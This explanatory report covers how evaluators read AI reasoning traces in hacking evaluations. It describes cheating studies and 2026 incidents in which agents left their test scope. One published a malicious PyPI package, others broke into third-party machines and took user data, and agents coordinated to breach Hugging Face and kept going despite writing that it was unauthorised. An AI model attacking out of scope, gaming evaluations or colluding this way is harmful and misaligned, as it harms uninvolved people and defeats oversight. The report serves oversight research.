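# What written reasoning reveals about an AI model's intent in cybersecurity evaluations

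## What are these evaluations, and what is a reasoning trace?

A cybersecurity evaluation tests how well an AI model can break into computer systems. The evaluator connects a language model to software tools, sets it a goal and lets it work alone, often for hours. A model working this way is called an agent. Most current models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and evaluators read it to find out how the model understood its situation. The traces became more important in 2026, when several models reached real organisations' systems during such tests and attacked them, while writing that the targets were simulated or belonged to the exercise.

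### Why developers and governments run hacking tests

Skill at finding weaknesses in software is useful to both defenders and criminals, so developers want to know how much of it a model has before they release it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began testing its models for this skill in February 2025, when it ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company needs to know what a model can do before it can design suitable safeguards.

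Governments test models too. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) said that companies and governments were examining models before deployment, but that the assessments often lacked transparency. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of models since 2023. One reason to track this ability is how quickly it is changing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate had been every eight months. Two models released soon after the February estimate exceeded both trends.

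### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

The basic unit of these tests is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task. The evaluator hides a short piece of text, the flag, which the agent can reach only by defeating some protection. In one task from the *3CB* set, the agent must search a very long record of old commands for a password. In another, a hidden service releases the flag once the agent defaces a web page. AISI's own suite has 71 tasks, which cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking codes and working out what a compiled program does (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

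*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test. The agent has two tools, one for running commands inside a container (a walled-off compartment on a computer) and one for submitting an answer. The flag is in a file outside the container. The evaluators tell the agent that it is in a container and has to get out, but not which weakness they have built in. The score depends only on whether the submitted text matches the flag.

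This makes success easy to measure, but finding the flag doesn't show how the agent reached it. During development, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended routes to the flag, two of which used default login credentials left in the test machine. They closed those routes, and they check the transcripts of successful runs for new ones. A transcript is the full record of a run: the instructions, the reasoning trace, the actions and whatever the tools returned.

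A CTF task usually tests one skill, while a cyber range is a simulated network of machines where the agent must chain many steps together. AISI began by adapting public CTF tasks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that it then built its own ranges because the public tasks were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from a first look at the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also from AISI, reports the first complete solution by a model, in three out of ten attempts, in April 2026. A newer version of the same model has since fully solved both of AISI's ranges.

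The ranges in that evaluation were still easier than real networks, because nobody was defending them and setting off alarms carried no penalty. An agent gained nothing by hiding, so a transcript that shows it acting openly is weak evidence that it meant no harm.

### The agent's loop

A program called a scaffold, or harness, runs the test. It sends the model the instructions, and the model replies with some reasoning and a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or load a web page. Each such request is called an action. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model, which reasons again and chooses its next action. This repeats until the model submits the flag, gives up, or reaches its limit on time or text. No human needs to take part. The accumulated text is the model's working memory of the run, so the model can't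 use anything missing from it unless it can look it up again.

In an invented run, the agent is told that it is taking part in a security exercise, that a flag is in the payroll records of a company named Harrow Freight, and that there is no internet access.

| Step | Reasoning trace | Action | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "First I need to know which machines I can reach." | List the machines on the network | A web server and a file server answer |
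| 2 | "Payroll data is more likely to be on the file server." | Open the shared folder | A staff handbook with a temporary password and the address of an outside payroll site |
| 3 | "The payroll site may be the next stage. I'll see if it responds." | Load the page | A login page with a valid security certificate and another company's name on it |
| 4 | "There is no internet here, so this is a simulation of a payroll site. I'll try the password." | Log in | The site accepts the password |

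The statement at step 4 is a stated belief, meaning something the model writes about its situation, whether or not it guides what the model does. It could be correct, since a careful designer might well have built a fake payroll site with a convincing certificate. It could also be wrong, in which case the agent has just broken into a stranger's account. The tool results fit either possibility, and the model's only stated reason is the sentence about internet access in its instructions.

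Real transcripts look like this but are far longer. The runs in which Claude models reached real systems lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, according to Anthropic's later alignment assessment of those incidents, and one contains 1,881 actions. Anthropic numbers each stretch of reasoning by the action that follows it, so the reasoning for action 100 is whatever the model wrote between actions 99 and 100. Some actions have no written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 decides at each step how much to write, if anything, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that it rarely produced a trace for the actions AISI had classed as cheating.

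### The usual test conditions

The targets are fictional, but evaluators give them realistic details such as company names, staff, documents and working websites, because they would learn little from a bare puzzle about what a model could do to a real company. As Anthropic pointed out in its July report, a target that looks real is therefore not in itself clear evidence to a model that it has left the exercise.

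Evaluations differ in whether they give the model internet access. Most of Anthropic's test environments have no connection, and the company tells the model so, presumably to stop it wasting effort on outside resources. In the tests behind its *Incident Report*, AISI left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it. A reader of a trace therefore needs to know what the evaluator told the model about internet access and whether it was true. The statement "You do not have internet access" describes the environment but doesn't forbid anything. If it turns out to be false, the agent has a wrong premise and no rule against going online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks evaluators to write an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet".

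Evaluators also switch off the safeguards against misuse. These are mainly classifiers, separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. With the classifiers on, a model might score low because they blocked its work, not because it lacked the ability. In 2024, *3CB* reported that OpenAI's o1 models did poorly on its tasks because of "aggressive safety filtering". AISI, as a trusted tester, can disable the classifiers, and does so to see the most a model can do.

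Removing the classifiers leaves the model's own safety training in place. Developers sometimes test "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training, but the Claude models in the 2026 incidents were not helpful-only. Their conduct is therefore some evidence of how training had shaped them, although members of the public would have used the released product with the classifiers on.

### Scope, and the trouble with reading intent

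Every hacking test has a scope, the set of systems and methods that the agent may use or attack, though evaluators do not always write it down. Each task in AISI's cyber evaluations has a defined scope and rules that limit the intended solution. AISI counts going outside them as cheating, but does not assume that the model meant to deceive anyone. The prompts in Anthropic's incidents stated that there was no internet access, but did not list which systems were in scope or limit where the agent could look for the flag.

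Scope matters so much because the task itself removes most of the usual warning signs. If an AI assistant in an office wrote, "I can use this password to get into her account without her noticing," readers would rightly be alarmed. In a CTF task the same sentence is competent work, because the exercise is, as Anthropic puts it, "by design an instruction to attack an external system". Searching the transcripts for mentions of stolen passwords or malicious code would flag nearly every good run. Stubbornness is not much of a sign either, because these tests reward persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times.

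A good run and a harmful one may differ only in whose computer the model attacks. To judge the model's intent, an investigator has to ask what it thought the target was and whether it thought it had permission to attack. Companies hire people to break into their real systems, so a model could think a target is real and still think the attack is allowed. What the model wrote is usually the most direct evidence on both questions.

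### Compaction, and two kinds of summary

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run exceeds that limit. A common solution is compaction, in which the scaffold pauses the run, has a model summarize the older part of the transcript, and replaces that part with the summary. McFadyen and colleagues did this in their main experiment whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their data for The Last Ones come from runs with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, a count that includes the text the model rereads at every step.

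*RECAP* (2026) describes the summary as a handoff note that gives the progress so far, the main observations and a possible next step. At the next compaction, the agent summarises that note together with everything since, so an early remark may be condensed several times. *Slipstream* (2026) explains that after compaction the agent works from the summary as if it were the full record of the run.

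Compaction preserves some kinds of information better than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule that exists only in the conversation is lost if a summary omits it. In records of real sessions between users and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. Those sessions were not hacking tests, but a limit on scope is the same kind of instruction and could be lost in the same way. Compaction can also remove the reasons for an earlier decision. For example, an agent might guess at step 4 that a site is simulated, and hundreds of steps later a summary might state this as fact and leave out the doubtful evidence for it. Anthropic observed abrupt changes in what one model said about its situation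 after compactions, especially after the second.

Investigators therefore need the summaries as well as the traces, but they may not be able to get the summaries. AISI's *Compaction*, a documentation page for the institute's testing software Inspect, lists an automatic setting that tries the model developer's compaction service first and falls back on a written summary. OpenAI's service returns an encrypted item, which an outside evaluator presumably cannot read.

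In a summarised trace, the model reasons at full length and the developer shows the user a shortened version. Anthropic's developer documentation states that the visible thinking text is always a summary, and that the raw chain of thought is sent alongside it in encrypted form. Anthropic's guide to extended thinking gives preventing misuse as a reason. Unlike a compaction summary, which changes what the agent knows when it takes its next step, a summarised trace changes only what the reader sees. The loss can still be serious for an investigator. A summary might render "this is a simulation" and "this is probably a simulation, and if not I'm in trouble" the same way, even though the difference could decide a case.

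Evaluators with special access can often read the raw text. In its study of cheating, AISI quoted raw reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, but it excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from the reasoning analysis because it lacked full access to their traces.

### What the words are worth

Suppose an investigator reads a model's complete raw trace and finds the sentence "this is a simulation" just before an attack on a real company. What can the investigator learn from that sentence? The model may have weighed the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion. It may have been repeating the evaluator's claim about internet access, or a line from a compaction summary. Or it may have been going to attack anyway and written the sentence to justify continuing; how much written reasoning drives a model's actions is disputed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had believed its targets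 were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

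## How do evaluators find the traces worth reading?

Investigators have to find a sentence such as "this is a simulation" before they can argue over it. One round of testing can produce thousands of transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words, and a developer's archive holds hundreds of millions. Programs and language models therefore do most of the reading, and people mainly see what those tools pick out.

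### What reviewers look for

Much transcript review is quality control: evaluators want to know whether they can trust a CTF score.

A low score may mean that the model refused to try. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (AISI, 2025) examined 6,390 attempts by nine unnamed models at the institute's 71 CTF tasks. One model had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. AISI noticed this from the length of the model's transcripts, about 30% of which ran to some 800 messages. In those, 95% of the model's messages were a version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually typed into the tool for submitting flags. AISI could not tell whether the model was able to solve tasks it had never attempted. Other models gave up less openly, working for a while before declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help.

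Deliberate underperformance (often called sandbagging) is harder to identify because a model that holds back and a model that lacks the skill can produce the same weak attempt. Evidence would have to come from the reasoning trace, or from the same model doing better under other conditions. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for a related behaviour, sabotage of safety research by models working as coding assistants. They confirmed no cases in four frontier models, though two Claude models often refused to take part.

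Some tasks are broken because a tool is missing or a setting blocks the intended solution. A simple text search for an error such as "command not found" often reveals these faults. Broken tasks matter for judging intent as well as for scoring. AISI found that in several of the runs it examined after its July 2026 incident, a misconfigured prompt had made the task look unsolvable within its intended scope.

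A high score can also mislead if the agent cheated. Reviewers also look for out-of-scope actions, whatever the score, because these may harm someone outside the test.

### Two studies of cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman reported the work in late 2025. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, so that solving the task is no longer a valid measurement. AISI counts going outside a task's scope or rules as cheating, so it would include an agent that attacks a stranger's server but doesn't find the flag. CAISI's definition doesn't clearly cover that agent, because it is about solving the task.

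CAISI's results cover hacking and programming tests. The percentages are lower bounds.

| Test | What the agent had to do | How models cheated | Logs in which cheating produced a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve tasks from hacking contests | Searched online for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Exploit a specific known flaw | Crashed the server by a cruder method | 4.8% |
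| SWE-bench Verified | Repair bugs in open-source software | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair bugs in open-source software | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI checked on Cybench tried to guess at least one flag, and none of the guesses was right.

AISI's study, published in July 2026, counted attempts to cheat whether or not they succeeded. It covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 475 runs for each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). A language model read each run and labelled both the whole run and its individual actions. All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which would be about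 67 runs. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. On one task that a misconfiguration had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, so AISI thinks the details of training have a large influence.

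The difference between AISI's 14.1% and CAISI's 0.3% doesn't show that cheating increased, because AISI counted attempts, CAISI counted successes, and they tested different models on different tasks. The rules also differed. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI's Cybench prompt had never told models not to look up flags or walkthroughs. Looking them up spoiled the measurement, but that alone is poor evidence that a model knew it was breaking a rule.

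AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning traces often didn't mention the cheating at all, so searching the traces for guilty-sounding remarks would have missed many of these runs. It seems better to search the actions and tool results for cheating first, and then read the reasoning around any that turns up.

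### How a model grader works, and how people check it

A model grader is a language model that reads a transcript and labels it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by AISI, CAISI, the independent evaluation organisation METR and others, explains how to build one. Its running example is a grader that detects refusals in CTF runs.

The evaluators began with a keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which missed refusals worded in other ways. They then gave a language model written definitions of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. The grader returns a category, an explanation and the numbers of the relevant messages. Readers can use those numbers to check the explanation against the transcript, because graders sometimes report content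 that isn't there. Graders can also lose track of details in the middle of a long transcript, or start doing the hacking task themselves.

To check a grader, people label a sample of transcripts and compare their labels with the grader's. The sample must include transcripts that the grader did not flag, or the check will reveal only false alarms. In the refusal example, the grader was 99.0% accurate across the four categories in a check of 400 samples. The check also showed that some models had abandoned tasks by claiming the tasks were unsolvable, which the definitions did not cover, so the researchers widened the category of indirect refusal to include this.

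Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so one researcher could supply the correct labels. Dubois and colleagues recommend several human raters for matters of judgement, because raters will often disagree. Whether a model read its evidence selectively is surely a matter of judgement. The guide lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the abstract behaviours for which the best method is still unsettled. High accuracy on refusals is therefore weak evidence of how well a grader would do on questions of belief.

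CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes using three models to review each transcript. Each reviewer scored its confidence in its detections from 1 to 10, and the published results count detections that averaged 5 or more. CAISI deliberately had early reviewers flag too much, such as any internet search, and people then read the detections and tightened the definitions. On CTF tasks, the reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating because designers hide flags in so many ways. They became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution. People confirmed every successful cheat that CAISI reported.

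AISI estimated how much its grader missed by testing it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. This check is sensible, but it can't measure how well the grader detects kinds of cheating that nobody has noticed yet.

These errors distort a reported rate in a predictable way. Let *p* be the true share of runs with some behaviour, *s* the share of those runs that the grader catches, and *f* the share of all other runs that it flags by mistake. The grader will then report a rate of

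*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose a grader catches 80% of real cases (*s*) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (*f*). If the true rate is 10% in one condition and 40% in another, the grader flags 12.5% and 35%, which are the wrong figures in the right order. The measured difference is (*s* − *f*) times the true one, or 22.5 percentage points instead of 30. Comparisons are least reliable when the behaviour is very rare, because nearly everything the grader flags is then a mistake. If the true rate were zero, it would still flag 5% of traces.

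Anthropic relied heavily on model graders in its assessment of the 2026 incidents and could not check all of their output by hand. It has the most confidence in results that compare conditions, such as a model's behaviour before and after an edit to the transcript, because these depend less on the grader's absolute calibration. Such comparisons are reliable only if the grader makes errors at the same rate in both conditions. Comparisons between models are riskier, since a grader may make more errors on a model that writes little reasoning. Even with a single model, an edit to the transcript could skew the comparison if it changed the style of the text the grader read.

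### Searching 481 million transcripts

The incidents Anthropic was looking for were extremely rare. For its July 2026 report, it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, it used an agentic search, in which a model explores the records with tools and decides where to look. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, dating from January.

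The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of helper agents and evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The incidents covered seven runs in all, four of them in one incident.

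The address scan flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. About one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts belonged to an incident, compared with one in 69 million in the whole collection.

With so many transcripts and so few real cases, Claude's review had to produce very few false alarms. If it had wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have had to read about 9,200 false alarms to find seven real cases. At one in 100,000, there would have been about 92, which a small team could manage. But testing a grader on a few hundred transcripts can't distinguish between those two error rates, because a grader with either rate would probably raise no false alarms.

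Making a reviewer stricter reduces false alarms but usually causes it to miss more real cases. A reviewer with a 90% chance of catching each bad run has only a 48% chance of catching all seven (0.9 to the seventh power) if its misses are independent, which they probably aren't. Dubois and colleagues warn that graders sometimes favour output from models similar to themselves, and here Claude was reviewing Claude. A reviewer may also be persuaded by the reasoning it reads, as Anthropic found when it tested some of its monitors on one of the incidents.

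Misses are much harder to discover than false alarms because they are in transcripts that nobody reads. The address scan left about 472 million transcripts unread. If seven bad runs were hidden among them, Anthropic would have to read a random 35%, or about 164 million transcripts, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding the four known incidents again is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. A stronger test would be to plant invented incidents that the search's designers had not seen. Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic examples to check a grader when real ones are scarce.

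The address scan probably missed little, since an agent can hardly attack a real website without leaving its address in the transcript. The January incident seems to have been missed in July because its transcript was not among those scanned, so a better grader would not have helped. Delays like this also have legal consequences because, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* pointed out, duties to report serious incidents, such as those in the EU's AI Act, begin only when a company knows of one.

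AISI discovered its own incident without reading any traces. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, using automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. When one run in twelve contains something serious, people can justify looking closely at every run. Another advantage of network monitoring is that a model can't change the record of where its traffic went by writing about simulations.

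AISI then scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have overlooked, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's archive is far larger, but even 40,000 transcripts are too many for people to read in full.

### Who can read the raw traces

An outside evaluator can usually record every action an agent takes, because the agent runs on the evaluator's machines. But the developer decides who sees the agent's raw reasoning.

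The transcript studies of 2025 made little use of hidden reasoning. AISI's automated scans of its 6,390 CTF attempts covered the models' visible commentary, one message at a time, but not their reasoning. Two of the reasoning models in that study hardly used their reasoning mode anyway, although AISI had set it to "high". CAISI says it gave its reviewers the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, and does not mention hidden reasoning.

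Access to traces was better in 2026, though uneven. AISI still lacked full access to GPT-5.5's traces in its July study of cheating. By November, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI had the full reasoning of all eight models they studied for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), including GPT-5.5. AISI had agreed terms with Anthropic for the incident transcripts. A few researchers at each organisation could read these unredacted, and a larger group could read versions with the sensitive information removed. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

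METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators. This breadth matters because an outsider who receives only the transcripts a company selected can check the company's interpretation of them, but can't find what it overlooked. The fourth incident was discovered because Anthropic was preparing transcripts for METR.

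The public sees much less. Anthropic has published the transcript of its Mythos 5 incident, but such releases are rare. Published quotations also may not be the model's own words. A diagram from AISI's August incident report, reproduced by Willison (2026), labels its excerpt of model reasoning as summarised, while Järviniemi and colleagues mark theirs as unsummarised.

No common standard governs any of this. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found that access to frontier models varies enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. CAISI suggests that evaluators who can't share transcripts at least publish how they configured the tests and reviewed the results.

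## What did the models write while they attacked real systems?

Apart from the published Mythos 5 transcript, outsiders have only short extracts from Anthropic's four incidents and the company's description of the rest. The models described their targets quite differently in these extracts.

The security firm Irregular built the CTF tasks in all four incidents. Anthropic's prompts told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in late July. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of its report hadn't detected the intrusions either.

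| Model | How it came to attack a real system | How it described the target | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Found a route to the internet and a plan that needed a public website | Simulated | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its assigned target and went looking for it | Part of a sealed copy of the internet | Broke into neighbouring machines and cloud accounts | The model recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
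| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company | Real, but part of the exercise | Downloaded and altered user records | The site stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke its own target by accident and couldn't abort | Part of the exercise | Took control of a stranger's machine and read one person's data | The model used up its token budget |

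### Claude Mythos 5 and the package registry

Mythos 5 had to hack a fictional company. By action 30 it had found credentials inside the exercise that gave it a route to the real internet. It also read a document in the exercise showing that someone at the company would regularly install a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. If the model published its own code there under that name, the company's machines would eventually run it.

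The document does look like a planted clue. Anthropic considers it plausible, though not certain, that the designers intended this solution. If so, the designers presumably wanted the agent to use a fake registry inside the exercise. The model therefore had some reason to expect a simulated PyPI, but the registry it found was real.

Mythos 5 settled on the plan between actions 60 and 69. Just before that, it had found that several public websites responded, and at action 59 it wrote that the environment contained a real or mirrored internet. At action 60 it wrote that one of these services worked fully, whether simulated or real, and moved on to the next step.

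At action 81, the model encountered PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its reasoning for action 82, it asked whether it was in a simulation. It wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real-world supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they trust) and would not be okay. It then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and kept trying to get an account.

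Anthropic seems to have been describing the same passage in July, when it quoted the model calling a real upload "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". The model decided that the upload would not be real partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates. The machines' clocks also showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment.

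The certificates were at least relevant evidence, since a fake internet would probably need its own certificate authority. But these authorities were genuine, and a model can't know about any that appeared after its training data ends. The date was hardly evidence at all, because models always run after their training data ends and should expect the date on a real machine to seem to be in the future.

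This passage shows that the model understood that publishing malware was wrong. It justified continuing by its answer to a single factual question, which it reached in one step. It was only "fairly confident" in that answer, so it could have been wrong. A few more checks would have taken a tiny part of a run of 1,881 actions, while a mistake would put malicious code on strangers' computers. According to Anthropic, the model never systematically tested whether its environment was real after it reached the internet.

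The model spent roughly the next 1,300 actions trying to publish the package. PyPI required an email address, and email providers required a phone number. To pay for a number, the model tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. In its trace, it interpreted each new obstacle as part of a simulation. At action 233 it wrote that there might be simulated text-message services, and at action 396 that the simulation's cryptocurrency processor might have a "simulate payment" button for developers. After finding several real web domains, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment."

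By this stage the model was treating realism as a sign of a good simulation, so almost nothing it could see on the internet would have changed its conclusion. Most of its actions don't show whether it meant what it wrote, because a real registry would also have required an email address and an account. But it also entered a well-known test card number at what it called a simulated Stripe checkout. A test card can't buy anything from a real shop, so this fits its stated belief slightly better than a belief that the checkout was real, though trying the card had no downside in either case.

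The model eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked, and published the package. PyPI removed it within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. At action 1447, Mythos 5 described this scanning as a realistic simulation. One company's scanner had leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

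Anthropic said in July that a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise.

### The internal research model's sealed replica

Another incident involved a model that Anthropic has not named but expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5. The model attacked its assigned target through a gateway for 471 actions. Then the target disappeared, because the evaluation environment automatically shut such machines down after 24 hours. The model went looking for the target and ended up on the public internet.

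This model did investigate where it was. Between actions 597 and 628 it wrote about 50,000 tokens on the question and ran a series of tests, which Anthropic describes in its September assessment. Some results looked odd. A request that had worked earlier now failed, and the reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model thought was far too fast for a round trip to the real internet through its relay. A well-known public storage site seemed to be missing.

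Other results suggested that the model was connected to the real internet. At action 613 it found that a certificate authority on its machine matched the real one's published fingerprint, and that several providers had presented genuine certificates. This is strong evidence because a simulated website that copies a real site's certificate still can't complete a secure connection without the matching secret key.

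At action 627 the model wrote three skull emojis and suggested that the date wasn't really June 2026. It asked, "What if the whole eval runs in a FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA". Like Mythos 5, it treated an unexpected date as a clue. By action 635 it had adopted the idea and wrote that it had a faithful replica in front of it and that everything beyond the gateway was part of the challenge's sealed environment.

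The model then scanned roughly 9,000 targets, according to Anthropic's July report. It decided that the live machines near its lost target belonged to other competitors in the same exercise and were therefore in scope. This wouldn't follow even if the replica had existed, since a machine set up for one competitor isn't obviously a fair target for another. The machines actually belonged to organisations with no connection to the test. From action 772, the model broke into them, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling a machine remotely.

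Between actions 1100 and 1237, the name of a real company appeared in the material the model was reading. At action 1213 the model was still writing that the world was full of other teams' challenges. At action 1238, 466 actions after the break-ins began, it recognised the company as real, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it.

In July Anthropic described this stop as the behaviour it most wanted to see, although it would have preferred the model to stop sooner. When the company later restarted the model from the same point many times, the model rarely stopped, so the original stop may have been luck.

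### Claude Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without making progress. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name.

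It did not describe this business as simulated. At action 1820 it exclaimed that this was a real website it could reach from its workstation, and planned to look there for a hint about the flag or a list of users. At action 1863 it counted 433 users, called them real app users, and tried to work out which name was the flag. It later deleted a user account and took users' chat histories. At action 2070, after it had lost access, it still reasoned that the exercise's creator had added someone to the database to serve as the flag.

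These statements could be consistent, since a real company could in principle have lent its website to the organisers. The model based its view on the site being reachable from the exercise network and sharing the target's name. The first reason has some force, because the model had been told it had no internet access, so anything it could reach should have been part of the exercise. But reaching a real public website also suggested that it did have internet access, and the model didn't follow that up. Opus 4.7 also found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which it may have taken as confirmation. Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left them behind.

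In the trace, the model hardly considered who had authorised an attack on a real company or whether 433 real people had agreed to it. Anthropic reported that the model eventually recognised the site as real in all four runs, and that in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the site was real didn't make it stop in any of the runs.

### The early Opus 4.6 that tried to give up

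The January incident involved a version of Opus 4.6 saved before its training was complete. The model made its task impossible by giving the target machine a network address that clashed with another machine's. It realised this and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the abort command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

In between, it looked for other ways to reach the target and found the same route to the internet that the internal research model later used. At action 904 it wrote that the machines it could see were probably not part of its challenge and might be random cloud computers. At action 911 it asked whether one address was just another random server, and whether it could connect to that address with a stolen credential. At action 1271, however, it noted that a group of machines had all started at the same time, and took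 this as a sign that someone had just set them up for the exercise.

By Anthropic's count, the model described its target as part of the exercise in 87% of its blocks of reasoning and raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in 1%. It never called the environment simulated or questioned whether it had authority to attack. It gained administrator access to a third party's machine, collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's private information.

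Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the others, largely because the model tried to stop. Those attempts are good evidence that it wasn't determined to win no matter what. They are weaker evidence of concern for other people, because it tried to quit when the task became impossible, before it had reached anyone else's machine. When it later suspected the machines might belong to strangers, it carried on. The broken command didn't force it to attack anyone, since it could have used the rest of its budget doing nothing useful.

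### What OpenAI's models wrote

An OpenAI model had a similar accident in Irregular's environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that a model which had been told it had no internet access had broken into a real website whose address happened to match the name of its fictional target. OpenAI wrote that the model did this "mistaking it to be part of the simulated environment", but quoted none of its reasoning. In the Opus 4.7 incident, which also began with a shared name, the model wrote that the site was real. Without the reasoning of OpenAI's model, outsiders can't tell whether it thought the site was simulated or knew the site was real and wrongly thought it was allowed to attack it.

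Much more is known about the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disclosed it on 21 July. During a test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal software server, not through a connection left open by mistake. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

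Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. The agents often wrote that their actions were not allowed. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one of them reasoned. The investigators saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

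A few agents hesitated. One decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another noticed that a stolen key would let it shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. It held back because of the ethical risk, but kept using its stolen access in other ways. Such doubts rarely made much difference. Over 90% of the agents that were active on the message board when the attack began joined in.

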